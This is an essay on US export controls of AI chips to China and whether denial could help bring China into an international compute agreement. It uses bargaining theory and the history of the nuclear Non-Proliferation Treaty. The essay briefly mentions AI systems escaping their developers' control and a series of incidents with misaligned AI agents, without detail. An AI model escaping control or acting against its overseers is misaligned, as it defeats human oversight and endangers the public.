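# Denying China AI chips or including it in a compute agreement: can the first lead to the second?

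## What does it mean to deny China chips, and what would it mean to include it?

Export controls on artificial intelligence (AI) chips are government rules about who may buy the specialised processors that companies use to train and run large AI models. The United States introduced the main controls aimed at China in October 2022. Many proposals for an international agreement on AI safety need China as a member, because China and the United States are far ahead of every other country in building advanced models. The two policies seem to conflict. A government that denies a rival chips today may want that rival to sign a treaty later, and denying the chips could make the rival more or less likely to sign, or have no effect.

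### Why governments control chips

Compute is the computing power used to train and run AI models. Developers of the most capable models, called frontier models, need it to train them, to run experiments that improve the next ones, and to serve users. Its value may also be rising. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) argues that as AI systems learn to do research, adding compute becomes like adding researchers, as well as workers for the economy and the military.

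China is strong in most of the other ingredients of AI. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, points out that China produces more science and engineering PhDs than the United States and several times as much electricity, and that its developers can use the same public internet data. Chips are the exception, because making them depends on a chain of firms that almost nobody can replace.

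An AI chip has two main parts. The logic die, a small piece of silicon, does the arithmetic. Stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside it store data and supply it fast enough to keep the logic die working. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the leading chips but does not manufacture them. TSMC in Taiwan makes the logic dies, while SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all the HBM. TSMC depends on lithography machines, which use light to project circuit patterns onto silicon. Only ASML in the Netherlands builds the most advanced kind.

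A country that loses access to one link in the chip supply chain makes worse chips. SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, cannot buy the best lithography machines, and the research group Epoch AI expects this to keep SMIC at roughly the 5-nanometre level until at least the end of the decade. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, while the TSMC process used for Nvidia's Rubin chips fits about 224 million.

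### How a licence works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, lists goods that exporters need a licence to send to certain destinations. Exporters name the buyer and the use in their application, which BIS reviews under a published policy. That policy can be a presumption of approval, case-by-case review, or a presumption of denial, which means BIS refuses the licence unless it finds a reason to grant it. For China, BIS (2023) set a presumption of denial on advanced AI chips, the data-centre chips powerful enough to fall under the controls.

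The rules also apply outside the United States. They cover chips that foreign factories make with American technology, so TSMC too may need permission from the US government. Guidance from BIS (2026) confirms that a company headquartered in China needs a licence even for chips used in an office or data centre abroad.

BIS decides which chips count as advanced using total processing performance (TPP), which is roughly the number of operations a chip performs each second, in trillions, times the bit length of the numbers it handles. Arithmetic on longer numbers takes more work, so multiplying by bit length makes chips designed for short numbers comparable with chips designed for long ones. Nvidia's H100, from 2022, performs about 2,000 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, for a TPP of about 16,000. IFP puts that at almost ten times the control threshold. The newer B300 performs 13,500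 trillion operations a second on 4-bit numbers, for a TPP of about 54,000.

TPP doesn't measure memory. The H200 has the same logic die as the H100, and so about the same TPP, but it has more and better HBM and runs trained models faster.

### From denial to membership

Denial is a policy of refusing to supply a state with chips, or the machines to make them, whatever it promises about their use. The presumption of denial in the 2023 rule comes close to this. A Chinese buyer could not improve its chances much by offering to let inspectors in, because the rule did not provide for such an offer.

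Conditional access means supplying chips or renting out compute only if the recipient follows stated rules and accepts checks. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved the H200 and similar chips to case-by-case review for China, on terms that included a cap on volume and screening of remote users. These terms apply to sales and place no obligations on the Chinese state, and the seller's government can withdraw them on its own.

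An inclusive regime would be an international agreement on AI compute that China could join, with duties and benefits for every member, including the United States. No such agreement exists. Under one version, members might declare their large data centres, accept limits on the biggest training runs and admit inspectors, in exchange for a secure right to buy chips. The nearest working model is the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states without nuclear weapons accept inspection and may receive civilian nuclear technology.

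These are points on a scale, and a government can choose different points for different things it controls. In the summer of 2026 the United States denied China advanced lithography machines and offered it H200s on conditions. It left rented compute largely open, and Chinese companies trained models in data centres in Thailand and Malaysia, according to AsiaOne's *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026), a Reuters report. Calling American policy "denial" therefore obscures these differences, and with them the possibility of bargaining over rented compute while refusing to negotiate over lithography machines.

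### Four years of turns

American policy has moved in both directions since 2022.

- October 2022, tightening: BIS requires licences for advanced AI chips and chipmaking machines bound for China.
- October 2023, tightening: BIS redraws the chip thresholds, adds destinations and covers Chinese companies' operations abroad.
- December 2024, tightening: BIS extends the controls to HBM and to more chipmaking machines.
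- January 2025, tightening: the AI Diffusion Rule, formally BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, sets up worldwide licensing, and a separate rule from BIS (2025) makes chip factories vet their customers more closely.
- April 2025, tightening: the Trump administration requires a licence for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to fit under the earlier limits.
- May 2025, loosening: BIS announces that it will not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule.
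- August 2025, loosening: the Commerce Department begins to license H20 sales to China.
- September 2025, tightening: BIS extends its trade blacklist to companies that blacklisted firms own by half or more.
- November 2025, loosening: BIS suspends that extension until 9 November 2026, in a notice in the Federal Register (2025).
- January 2026, loosening: BIS opens case-by-case review for the H200, five weeks after President Trump announced that he would allow the sales.
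- May 2026, tightening: BIS guidance insists on licences for Chinese-owned companies outside China.
- November 2026, tightening: a new rule restricts the renting of compute to Chinese companies through data centres abroad.

The controls have grown over the whole period. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes the trend as clear, though it came "in fits and starts" (*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). More controls may follow. By the end of November 2026, shipments of Nvidia's Hopper chips, which include the H200, had halted, and the White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett was promising tighter controls if officials confirmed that the most advanced chips had reached China. Tao (2026) reported both developments in *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*, for the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

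The policy changes also reflect a dispute inside the administration. The Commerce Department issued the November rule but, unusually, announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it. Asked about the dispute, Trump said that one side wanted to be friendly with China and the other wanted "a blowup", and that both views were acceptable. A Chinese official would have trouble using the list above to predict the next change.

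### Where China stands at the end of 2026

Chinese AI models are months behind American ones. In *America and China*, a November 2026 Freedom Frequency essay, Dan Wang puts the American lead at six to nine months. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, also gives nine months as the upper end. These estimates depend on the test, and the best Chinese models are closer than that on some benchmarks.

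The gap in chips is far larger. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips, will make 1.5 million of them in 2026, against Nvidia's 5.9 million. Huawei's chips are also much weaker. Measured in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s that would give the same performance, Huawei's output comes to 880,000 and Nvidia's to 23 million. That puts Huawei at less than 4% of Nvidia's total, and at most 6% within Epoch AI's error range. According to IFP, Huawei does not plan to make a chip that matches Nvidia's H200 before the last quarter of 2027.

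Even that output relies partly on foreign parts. According to Epoch AI's breakdown, about 510,000 of the 1.5 million chips use HBM that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled in, and half of the total use slower memory. If Huawei had only Chinese HBM, its output could stay near 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

China has more compute than its chip production would suggest, because it has also bought and smuggled chips. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that since 2022 about 10% of the world's AI compute has ended up in China and 72% in the United States. The median estimate for chips smuggled into China through 2025 is 660,000 H100-equivalents, roughly a third of all the compute China had, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Neither the 10% share nor the smuggling estimate includes compute that Chinese companies rent abroad.

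China has the buildings and electricity for more AI compute. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) counts more than 24 gigawatts of data-centre capacity in China, against 56 in the United States by the end of 2026. China therefore has over two-fifths as much power capacity as the United States for all kinds of computing, but only about a seventh as much AI compute. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses satellite images of cooling equipment to estimate the power of Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, and from that its chips. The estimate is 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a wide margin of error. Horinger is probably among the largest AI data centres in China, but it has only about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

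Export controls are not the only cause of the shortage at Chinese labs. Brookings, another Washington think tank, attributes it partly to Chinese companies having less money to spend. Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025. Without the controls, Chinese companies would still buy fewer chips than American ones, but they would buy many more than they can now, which is why the offer of chips is valuable.

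### Two aims

Defenders of the controls give two reasons for them, which are easy to confuse. One is to keep the United States ahead of China. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House of Representatives' committee on China, welcomed the November rule, saying it would "help protect America's lead in the AI race" (Select Committee on the CCP, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026). The AI company Anthropic has also called for tighter controls so that democracies can secure a commanding lead by 2028. The official justification is narrower but also concerns relative strength. BIS's 2023 rule cites China's effort to surpass the military capabilities of the United States and its allies.

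The other aim is to prevent dangerous AI, whoever builds it, such as systems that escape their developers' control or help someone make a biological weapon. For this aim, a lead has no value in itself but is useful if it gains time. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* defends extending the lead for that reason, and adds that doing so would strengthen the American negotiating position.

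Suppose China offered to limit its most powerful models and let foreign inspectors verify the limits, in return for chips. Someone who wants the United States to stay ahead would consider this a poor trade, because the chips would narrow the gap even if China kept every promise. Someone who fears dangerous AI might prefer the offer to denial, because denial slows Chinese developers but doesn't limit what they do with the compute they have. If Chinese models are six to nine months behind American ones, a dangerous capability that appears in an American lab in January could appear in a Chinese one by autumn.

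But the second view does not always favour a trade. Parrack, writing after a series of incidents with misaligned AI agents, argues that the United States has room to slow its own frontier development because it has about nine times China's compute. Selling China enough chips to cut that ratio to three to one, for example, might secure Chinese restraint but leave American labs feeling that they could no longer slow down. Whether the exchange made anyone safer would depend on how much compute changed hands and whether inspectors could detect a violation in time.

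## Why might withholding chips make a later agreement easier, and why might it make one harder?

A state joins an agreement when it expects to do better inside than outside. Withholding chips worsens China's outside option, which is what it could obtain or build for itself without joining. That should make an agreement more attractive, but withholding chips also gives China reasons to make its own and to doubt any American promise to supply them.

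### Leverage and trust

People who see denial as leverage think of AI development as a race. A country that expects to lose would gain from a halt that binds both sides, but it has little reason to stop if it expects to win. If chips are what China lacks, selling them before an agreement would remove its main reason to sign one. The law professor Peter Salib makes a recent version of this case in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026). He grants that China will not accept a deal that puts it permanently in second place. He therefore argues that the United States should seek a deal that binds both countries, and be ready to threaten throttling, or deliberate restriction, to get it.

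Both sides of the question came up in an exchange on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website where people debate how to do the most good. A user called alesziegler defended Washington's decision to ease controls on the H200 chip. The user argued that if superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, might be near, the world needs a joint pause in AI development. In the user's view, competition between the United States and China is probably the biggest obstacle to a pause, so both countries should avoid hostile steps, especially in AI.

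A commenter who works on export controls disagreed, arguing that China would agree to pause only if the alternative was a race it was losing, and that states give up weapons as part of a treaty, not before one. The commenter added that the controls had already damaged China's trust in the United States, and that lifting them would give up the advantage they had provided without restoring that trust.

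The reply was that a deal needs both leverage and trust, and that only trust is scarce, because the United States has plenty of other leverage over China. Lifting the controls would restore some trust, just as asset prices partly recovered when President Trump partly reversed his tariffs, even though investors knew he might change his mind again. The comparison is not close, because an investor who guesses wrong about Trump can sell the next morning, whereas a government that has let its chip industry decline needs years to rebuild it.

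The rejoinder argued more persuasively that neither the Biden nor the Trump administration had meant to trade the controls for a pause. Withholding chips provides leverage only if the government intends to release them in exchange for something. Three months after the controls began, the think tank CNAS (2023) similarly observed that Washington had bet that impairing China's technology immediately was more valuable than keeping leverage for later.

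### A condition for joining

A small illustration with invented numbers helps to separate these claims. Suppose that China joins an agreement if

q × g + r > c

Here g is what China gains from access to chips beyond its outside option, and q is the probability that the access arrives and lasts. r is the value to China of American restraint, and c is what China loses by letting others check its compute. g, r and c share the same arbitrary scale.

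| Illustrative case | g | q | r | c | q × g + r | Does China join? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips scarce, promise fairly believable | 10 | 0.6 | 2 | 7 | 8 | Yes |
| Better substitutes, weaker promise | 6 | 0.4 | 2 | 7 | 4.4 | No |
| Chips worth nothing, restraint worth a lot | 0 | any | 8 | 7 | 8 | Yes |

The leverage argument is mainly about g, since denial makes access worth more. It is also partly about r, because the side that is losing gains more from a halt. The trust argument is about q. People who warn that denial leads to more spending on substitutes expect g to shrink as Chinese chips improve.

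Because q multiplies g, a fall in one can cancel a rise in the other. If denial raises g from 6 to 10 but lowers q from 0.8 to 0.48, the product is 4.8 both times, so China needs chips more but is no closer to signing. With r and c as in the first row, China needs q above 0.5 when g is 10 but above 0.83 when g is 6, so a seller with strong competitors has to be much more trustworthy than a monopolist.

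The condition leaves out what China would lose by limiting its own models, but subtracting that loss from r would account for it. The condition also covers only China, and the United States would have to sign an agreement too.

### How much China needs the chips

In the short run, denial raises g. *Running on Ice*, from the research firm Rhodium Group, called the October 2022 controls a powerful brake on China's hopes of self-sufficiency, even as Chinese firms built a lot of capacity for older types of chip. With Huawei's 2026 output below 4% of Nvidia's, secure access to American chips would still be very valuable.

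It is less clear whether chips will remain a chokepoint. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) disputes that they will. Smugglers get round the controls, and developers such as the Chinese company DeepSeek have found ways to do more with less computing power. These efficiency gains are weaker evidence against a lasting chokepoint than they seem, because a lab that gets twice as much out of each chip may want additional chips more, and American labs can use the same methods.

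Substitutes are the bigger threat to g, but the controls may no longer be driving China to develop them. Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China’s AI Military Ambitions* argues that Beijing expects Washington to cut off supply at any time and will subsidise its chipmakers regardless, so strict controls would now add little to that effort. If so, selling chips would not keep China dependent, and withholding them loses less leverage than critics fear. But the same expectation makes q low, and a government that plans for the next cut-off won't concede much in return for a promise of supply.

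China may have another way to get chips. In *Rethinking the Small Yard, High Fence*, Triolo points to its countermeasures in rare earths and other critical minerals, and to the mutual leverage they create. If Beijing can use mineral restrictions to get chip controls eased, it can get some of the chips without accepting any limits on AI, and the part of g that depends on an agreement shrinks.

The most direct evidence about g is Huawei's output relative to Nvidia's and China's output of high-bandwidth memory. How Chinese buyers respond to offers of chips is also informative, though Beijing's slowness to approve H200 imports could reflect either a low g or a low q.

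### Whether China would believe the promise

Denial can be meant as brute force or as coercion, a distinction the economist Thomas Schelling drew in *The Diplomacy of Violence* (1966). Brute force takes or blocks something regardless of what the other side wants. Coercion works through the other side's choices, so the victim must be able to avoid the harm by giving way. Schelling uses jail as an example. If the purpose is to keep criminals off the streets, success means having many of them behind bars, but if the purpose is to deter crime, success means having few. Similarly, someone who wants to hold China back can measure success by the chips it fails to get, but someone who wants leverage has gained nothing from it for as long as the denial continues.

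Schelling also pointed out that a threat must come with a promise. "One more step and I shoot" works only if the other person believes that stopping will prevent the shot. In *The Art of Commitment*, he separates deterrence, which aims to keep someone from acting, from what he calls compellence, which aims to make someone act. The terms of deterrence are usually clear without being spelled out, as at a guarded border. Compellence is harder because the demand must be definite and have a deadline, and the pressure must be able to stop when the target complies.

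Using chip controls to bring China into an agreement would be what Schelling calls compellence, which means pressuring another side to act. The controls do not fit his description well, because the 2023 rule set no deadline and named no conduct by China that would end them. They do meet one of his requirements, that the pressure can be stopped, since officials can issue licences. Schelling also says that when compliance means years of good behaviour, the side applying pressure needs a hostage or some way to resume the pressure. Washington could keep the ability to resume it by supplying chips year by year. But the easier it is for Washington to stop deliveries, the less likely China will think they are to continue.

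In *Damned If They Do, Damned If They Don't*, the political scientist Reid Pauly describes a closely related problem he calls the assurance dilemma, in which actions that make a threat more believable also make it harder to believe that the threatener will hold back once the target complies. *When Do Threats Work?*, the introduction to Pauly's book on coercion, puts the success rate of American threats between 18% and 31%, depending on how one counts. It also reports that US National Security Strategy documents since 1987 contain on average thirteen times as many threats as assurances.

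Pauly gives three reasons why a target might expect punishment even after it complies, and all of them could apply to chips. One is that the coercer has several demands. In the 1980s South Africa's leaders concluded that giving up their nuclear programme would bring no relief, because other countries were also punishing them for apartheid. Washington justifies the chip controls by China's military ambitions, so China could accept every limit on dangerous AI and still lose its supply of chips over some other dispute. Pauly's remedy is to separate the demands, for instance by tying a stated quantity of chips to AI commitments alone.

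Another reason is that somebody else may punish the target anyway. Iran had to consider Israel, which was not a party to the 2015 nuclear negotiations. China would have to consider Congress, the next president, and officials who disagree with the negotiators, as the Commerce Department and the Treasury did in November 2026. In such cases, the coercer has to show that it controls those who might punish the target. Bills in Congress could make that easier or harder.

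Finally, a concession can reveal something that invites new demands. In the 1990s, Iraq admitted only what it thought its opponents already knew about its weapons programmes. A full Chinese declaration of data centres might similarly expose several hundred thousand smuggled chips and the routes they took. The United States and Britain dealt with this problem in Libya by privately showing Qaddafi's government how much they already knew.

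Chinese negotiators would surely bring up two cases that give them reason to doubt an American promise to allow chip sales. Qaddafi gave up his nuclear programme in 2003, and eight years later American and British air power helped to overthrow him. The United States also withdrew from the 2015 agreement with Iran. Even a government that intends to keep its promise may be unable to. War on the Rocks, a website on national security, notes that banks stay away from countries they associate with financial crime even after a deal has lifted sanctions. Similarly, a licence to sell chips to China would achieve little if manufacturers feared another reversal and sold their scarce output to other customers.

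Still, q does not have to be close to 1. Pauly finds that targets accept a greater risk of betrayal when the punishment they hope to escape is more severe, so in the illustration a large g can make up for a small q. Iran scaled back its weapons work in 2003 under military threat, even though no one had tried to reassure it. Of his cases, this one best supports the leverage argument, but Iran made only a partial concession and moved some of the work underground. A compute agreement would be of little use if China did the same.

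Research on the credibility of assurances is still at an early stage. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021) observed in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* that the subject had only recently begun to get the attention it deserved. For chips, the evidence to look for is whether a promised supply continues through a diplomatic quarrel or a change of president. In December 2026 the United States had not settled what it would promise. Rhodium Group, in *Recursive Self-Denial*, described a choice between a transactional approach to China and strict enforcement, and expected something in between.

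### What American restraint is worth

If Chinese leaders feared American AI enough, they might accept checks just to have the United States limit it, as in the last row of the table. The leverage argument is also most persuasive in this case, because a country that is falling behind has the most to fear from a continued race. But r depends on the terms, since a freeze that preserved the American lead would be worth far less to China than one that let it catch up. The value of r also depends on whether China believes that American labs would really stop, so China would need assurance that they would.

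Later in 2026, alesziegler started from the same premise as Salib but tentatively reached the opposite conclusion. In this view, China will not accept a subordinate position in AI, partly because its official history dwells on the century when foreign powers exploited its technological weakness. A deal would therefore have to set the same ceiling for both countries, and the further ahead the United States is, the more it would have to give up. Withholding chips might make Beijing more interested in a pause and Washington less interested. Alesziegler wonders whether this is why the superpowers signed nuclear arms treaties only after the Soviet Union had more or less caught up.

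In contrast, Parrack argues that a big advantage in compute gives the United States room to slow down. Both claims can be true, because a president with a long lead could give some of it up and still be ahead, but would have a harder time explaining the decision.

In the autumn of 2026 neither government was offering much restraint. Gewirtz and Sheehan judged in *How to Make the U.S.-China AI Race Less Dangerous* (2026) that neither country was ready to slow down, although they had plenty to discuss. Campbell thought in *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal* (2026) that a sweeping agreement was unlikely and saw an opening only for cooperation on the most dangerous risks. If the United States offered to cap its own labs, or China proposed equal limits without asking for chips, that would show r rising.

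### What giving way and being watched would cost

Governments also worry that a concession will weaken them in the next dispute. In *The Sanctions Paradox*, the political scientist Daniel Drezner (1999) argues that adversaries often impose sanctions on one another but rarely gain much from them, while sanctions between allies are rarer and more productive. He attributes the difference to the target's expectations. An ally considers only what it loses by conceding now, while a rival also fears that what it gives up will become leverage against it later and that a reputation for yielding will bring more threats. The illustration has no separate term for these fears, so they have to be included in c.

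However, Drezner (1999), in *The trouble with carrots*, also describes how coercion can lead to rewards. A threat burdens a government if it fails, because the government then has to carry it out, whereas a reward has to be delivered if it works. Governments also hesitate to strengthen a rival. They therefore tend to try coercion first, and some turn to rewards when it fails. By then the coercer has shown that it is tough, and its rival is weaker, so a reward seems less dangerous to give. A government could move from denying chips to offering them in the same way.

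The exchange would still be awkward because whoever delivers first has to trust the other. Drezner finds that international institutions help by giving members information about one another and a reason to protect their reputations. He also expects rivals to be the most eager to receive rewards, which fits poorly with Beijing's hesitation over the H200.

Inspection has a price of its own. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, model two states, one of which might arm in secret while the other monitors it. In each period the first state can pay a cost k to try to arm, and it succeeds with probability λ. If the attempt fails, the monitor detects it with probability τ. Let S be what the two sides save by avoiding an arms race or a war, and let T be how much better off the cheat is if it succeeds than if it is caught and punished. With δ as the weight the states put on the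 next period, a deal can deter secret arming only if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλT − k

The left side of the condition is the largest possible reward for compliance, multiplied by the chance that cheating forfeits it. The right side is the expected gain from cheating, minus its cost. More openness raises τ and makes the condition easier to meet, so a deal needs some minimum level of monitoring. But inspectors may also learn things that would help their government win a conflict. Above some level of monitoring, that government would do better to break the deal and use what it has learned, so monitoring also has a maximum. When the minimum is above the maximum, no deal is possible. Coe and Vaynman show that without this trade-off between transparency and security, some level of monitoring would always support a deal, however tempting it was to cheat.

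The trade-off is mild when the thing to inspect is large, slow to make and far from other secrets, like a plant that produces fissile material, the explosive core of a nuclear weapon. It is severe when civilian and military activities look alike or the state is secretive. Large data centres are easy enough to find, but the same chips can serve a hospital or an army, and China is a secretive state.

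Pauly explains Iraq differently from Coe and Vaynman. Pauly argues that Saddam Hussein stopped cooperating because he had concluded that sanctions would continue whatever he did, which is a very low q. Coe and Vaynman stress his belief that the United States would use inspections to help overthrow him, which is a very high c. Both explanations could be right, and we can't tell from this case which mattered more.

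China is similarly suspicious of talks on AI safety. Thorbecke (2026), in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, reports that Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster, warned that the talks could become another attempt to contain China's technology. She concludes that governments should keep the talks separate from their economic disputes, which would mean giving up chips as leverage over safety.

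Continuing to deny China chips gives that suspicion some basis. An inspector who counted the chips in a Chinese data centre would learn which smuggling routes worked, how quickly Huawei was improving and which imported parts it still needed. American officials could use this to design the next controls. China might find the same inspection much easier to accept if the controls were already easing, or if inspectors could confirm a limit on compute without learning where the chips came from.

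## What did the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty give states in return for restraint?

Governments began signing the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) in 1968, and it entered into force in 1970. It has 191 parties, counting North Korea, which announced its withdrawal in 2003. India, Israel, Pakistan and South Sudan never joined.

Diplomats usually call the treaty a bargain. Most members forgo nuclear weapons and admit inspectors, and in return they get civilian nuclear technology and a promise that the nuclear powers will work towards disarmament. The evidence that the technology persuaded them to join is weaker than this account suggests. If it did persuade them, access to chips might persuade a state to accept limits on AI.

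### The exchange on paper

Article IX defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. These are the United States, Russia (as successor to the Soviet Union), Britain, France and China, which joined only in 1992. Every other member joins as a non-nuclear-weapon state. Five of the eleven articles in the full text, UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, contain most of the exchange.

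Article I forbids the nuclear-weapon states to give nuclear weapons to anyone or help other states make them. They give up little by agreeing to this, because a state with the bomb seldom wants others to have it. Article II forbids the other members to receive nuclear weapons, make them or seek help in making them. They give up much more, although Article X allows any member to leave on three months' notice if "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its supreme interests.

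Article III requires non-nuclear-weapon states to accept safeguards, the accounting and inspections that show whether anyone has diverted nuclear material to weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) carries them out. Each state declares what material it has and where. Inspectors check these records by counting and weighing the material, and they use seals and cameras to monitor it between visits. They aim to detect the loss of roughly a bomb's worth (8 kilograms of plutonium, by the IAEA's figure) early enough for other governments to react. After the 1991 Gulf War revealed how much Iraq had hidden, the IAEA drew up the Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement that helps inspectors look for undeclared sites. Article III does not require the nuclear-weapon states to accept safeguards on their own plants.

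Article III also bars members from supplying nuclear material, or equipment designed to process it, to any non-nuclear-weapon state unless safeguards cover the material. This condition also applies to buyers outside the treaty. But while a member had to open all its peaceful nuclear activities to inspectors, a non-member could import a reactor by accepting inspectors there, and still keep them out of a neighbouring plant. So the treaty itself gave members no clear advantage over non-members in the nuclear trade.

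Article IV contains the main return for restraint. It recognises an "inalienable right" to use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, and members undertake to facilitate "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information. However, it specifies no quantities, prices or dates, and it doesn't oblige any supplier to sell a particular reactor to a particular buyer. In the earlier illustration's terms, Article IV offers a gain from access, g, but does little to raise q, the probability that states get that access and keep it. Article V also promised the benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions, for instance to dig canals, but no member ever received any.

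Article VI commits all parties to "pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the nuclear arms race and on disarmament. The International Court of Justice advised in 1996 that parties must conclude these negotiations as well as hold them. Neither the court nor the treaty set a timetable.

### How suppliers gave access

Nuclear technology was spreading before the treaty existed. In 1953 President Eisenhower announced Atoms for Peace, a plan to share civilian nuclear technology with other countries. According to *Rival Hierarchies and the Origins of Nuclear Technology Sharing* (2019), the Watson Institute's summary of research by the political scientists Jeff Colgan and Nicholas Miller, both superpowers abandoned secrecy and began sharing technology, including with allies such as France and China. Soon afterwards they together created the IAEA and put safeguards on this assistance.

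American officials saw early that supplying civilian nuclear technology could bring influence. In a 1957 report, the National Security Council expected American pre-eminence in this technology to help win acceptance of safeguards (quoted in Miller 2017, *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*).

India's 1974 nuclear test showed how little a weak condition could achieve. The explosive contained plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied and that used heavy water from the United States. India had promised to use the reactor only for peaceful purposes, and it called the test a peaceful explosion. The following year, the main exporters began meeting in London and became the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), which agrees common rules for nuclear exports. France took part although it had not joined the treaty. The rules are voluntary, and each government applies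 them through its own laws, so they work only if no large supplier undercuts the others.

Power reactors remained widely available. The suppliers were most cautious about enrichment, which raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and reprocessing, which extracts plutonium from used fuel. Both have civilian uses, but either can also produce material for the core of a bomb. In the 1970s the United States objected when other countries planned to sell such technology to Brazil, Iran, Pakistan, South Korea and Taiwan. Miller reports that in every case it at least partly succeeded in stopping the export or tightening the safeguards.

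In 1978 the United States began requiring buyers of its nuclear exports to accept safeguards on all their nuclear facilities, including those it had not supplied. The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) adopted the same rule in 1992. States that stayed outside the treaty and kept a plant closed to inspectors lost access to most of the world's reactor suppliers only after the group did so.

Most states had already joined the treaty by the time of the NSG's 1992 rule, so the rule cannot explain their decisions. It may have influenced some later ones, such as Argentina's in 1995 and Brazil's in 1998. But both countries had returned to civilian government in the 1980s and had since opened their nuclear plants to each other's inspectors, and either change could have led them to join without pressure from exporters.

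In 2008, at American urging, the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) made an exception for India. India agreed to put 14 of its 22 power reactors under safeguards and to continue its voluntary halt to nuclear tests. It kept its weapons, and its military plants stayed closed to inspectors. The waiver brought more Indian reactors under inspection, but it also gave India most of the trade that treaty members had been promised for renouncing the bomb. A government that had renounced the bomb could conclude that an important enough country could have both nuclear weapons and nuclear trade. Still, no state left the treaty over the waiver.

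### Did civilian technology make states hold back?

Fuhrmann (2009), in *Spreading Temptation*, found that countries that received civilian nuclear help were more likely to start a weapons programme and more likely to succeed, especially if they also faced threats to their security. This is the opposite of what we would expect if sharing civilian technology encouraged restraint. He compared more than 2,000 bilateral agreements on civilian nuclear cooperation, signed between 1950 and 2000, with the history of weapons programmes. Even training scientists or supplying a research reactor raised the risk.

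Miller's 2017 article counts power reactors instead of agreements, because over twenty countries in Fuhrmann's data signed agreements on nuclear power but never started building a power reactor. From 1954 to 2000, countries with an operating power reactor had a 0.17% annual chance of starting a weapons programme, compared with 0.25% for those without. When Miller also counted reactors under construction, the order reversed: 0.51% for countries with a reactor and 0.20% for those without. That difference falls just short of conventional statistical significance, and it shrinks a lot once he accounts for countries' wealth and industry. None of his nine statistical models showed a clear effect in either direction, though Miller acknowledges that weapons programmes are so rare that the tests have limited power to detect one.

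The individual cases also count against a strong link between nuclear power and weapons programmes. Twenty-eight countries had started building or inherited power reactors but had never pursued the bomb as of 2009. Only Argentina had a power reactor running before it began a weapons programme, and scholars dispute whether it ever wanted the bomb.

Miller's explanation is that reactors make a bomb technically easier but politically harder to build. They attract inspectors and foreign intelligence agencies, and they depend on supplies that other governments can cut off. When he wrote, thirty-one countries had working nuclear power programmes, but only twelve made fuel rods for the most common type of reactor. Some states that wanted secrecy did without power reactors, including Israel when it built its plutonium plant and Iraq when it acquired enrichment technology in the 1980s. In 1983 the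 CIA saw no weapons programme in Iraq, partly because it expected the Iraqis to start with a reactor.

Fuhrmann and Miller may disagree partly because they count different things. A cooperation agreement can pass on knowledge and then lapse, whereas a power station needs fuel for decades. If so, the form of access matters as much as the amount, and a supplier that wants lasting influence should prefer to provide things that need constant resupply.

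Neither study measures whether the offer of technology persuaded governments to join the treaty. Suppliers do not seem to have treated it mainly as a reward for joining. Fuhrmann's *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side* examines why suppliers signed the same set of agreements. He found that they wanted to strengthen their alliances and, among democracies, their ties with other democracies, but he found very little support for the idea that they were rewarding good conduct on nonproliferation. So a treaty member that was neither a supplier's ally nor a fellow democracy could keep every rule and still be a low priority.

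### What else held states back

The treaty's export rules also depend on suppliers being able to keep bomb-making technology scarce. Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, tested this on the gas centrifuge, a fast-spinning cylinder that enriches uranium. He studied the history of 21 centrifuge programmes and interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen countries, including Pakistan and Iran (MIT News, *3 Questions*). Kemp concluded that the technical barrier had gradually disappeared in the 1970s and 1980s. By his count, 14 countries had acquired centrifuges with only minimal technical and human resources (Nextgov, *Expert*, 2014).

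Yet most countries that developed centrifuges, including Italy and Sweden, did not build a bomb. Kemp thinks they valued their economic and security ties with countries opposed to proliferation, and that norms against nuclear weapons also mattered. Export controls therefore look like a way to gain time. If they delayed a centrifuge by ten or twenty years, governments still needed another reason not to use it to make a bomb once they had it.

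Many states may have held back because they risked losing American support. Nearly a dozen countries started nuclear weapons programmes between 1960 and 1980, but only a couple have done so since, according to a Brown University profile of the researcher Nicholas Miller. In *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014), Miller attributes the change to laws that Congress passed in the late 1970s, which made the American threat to punish proliferators credible.

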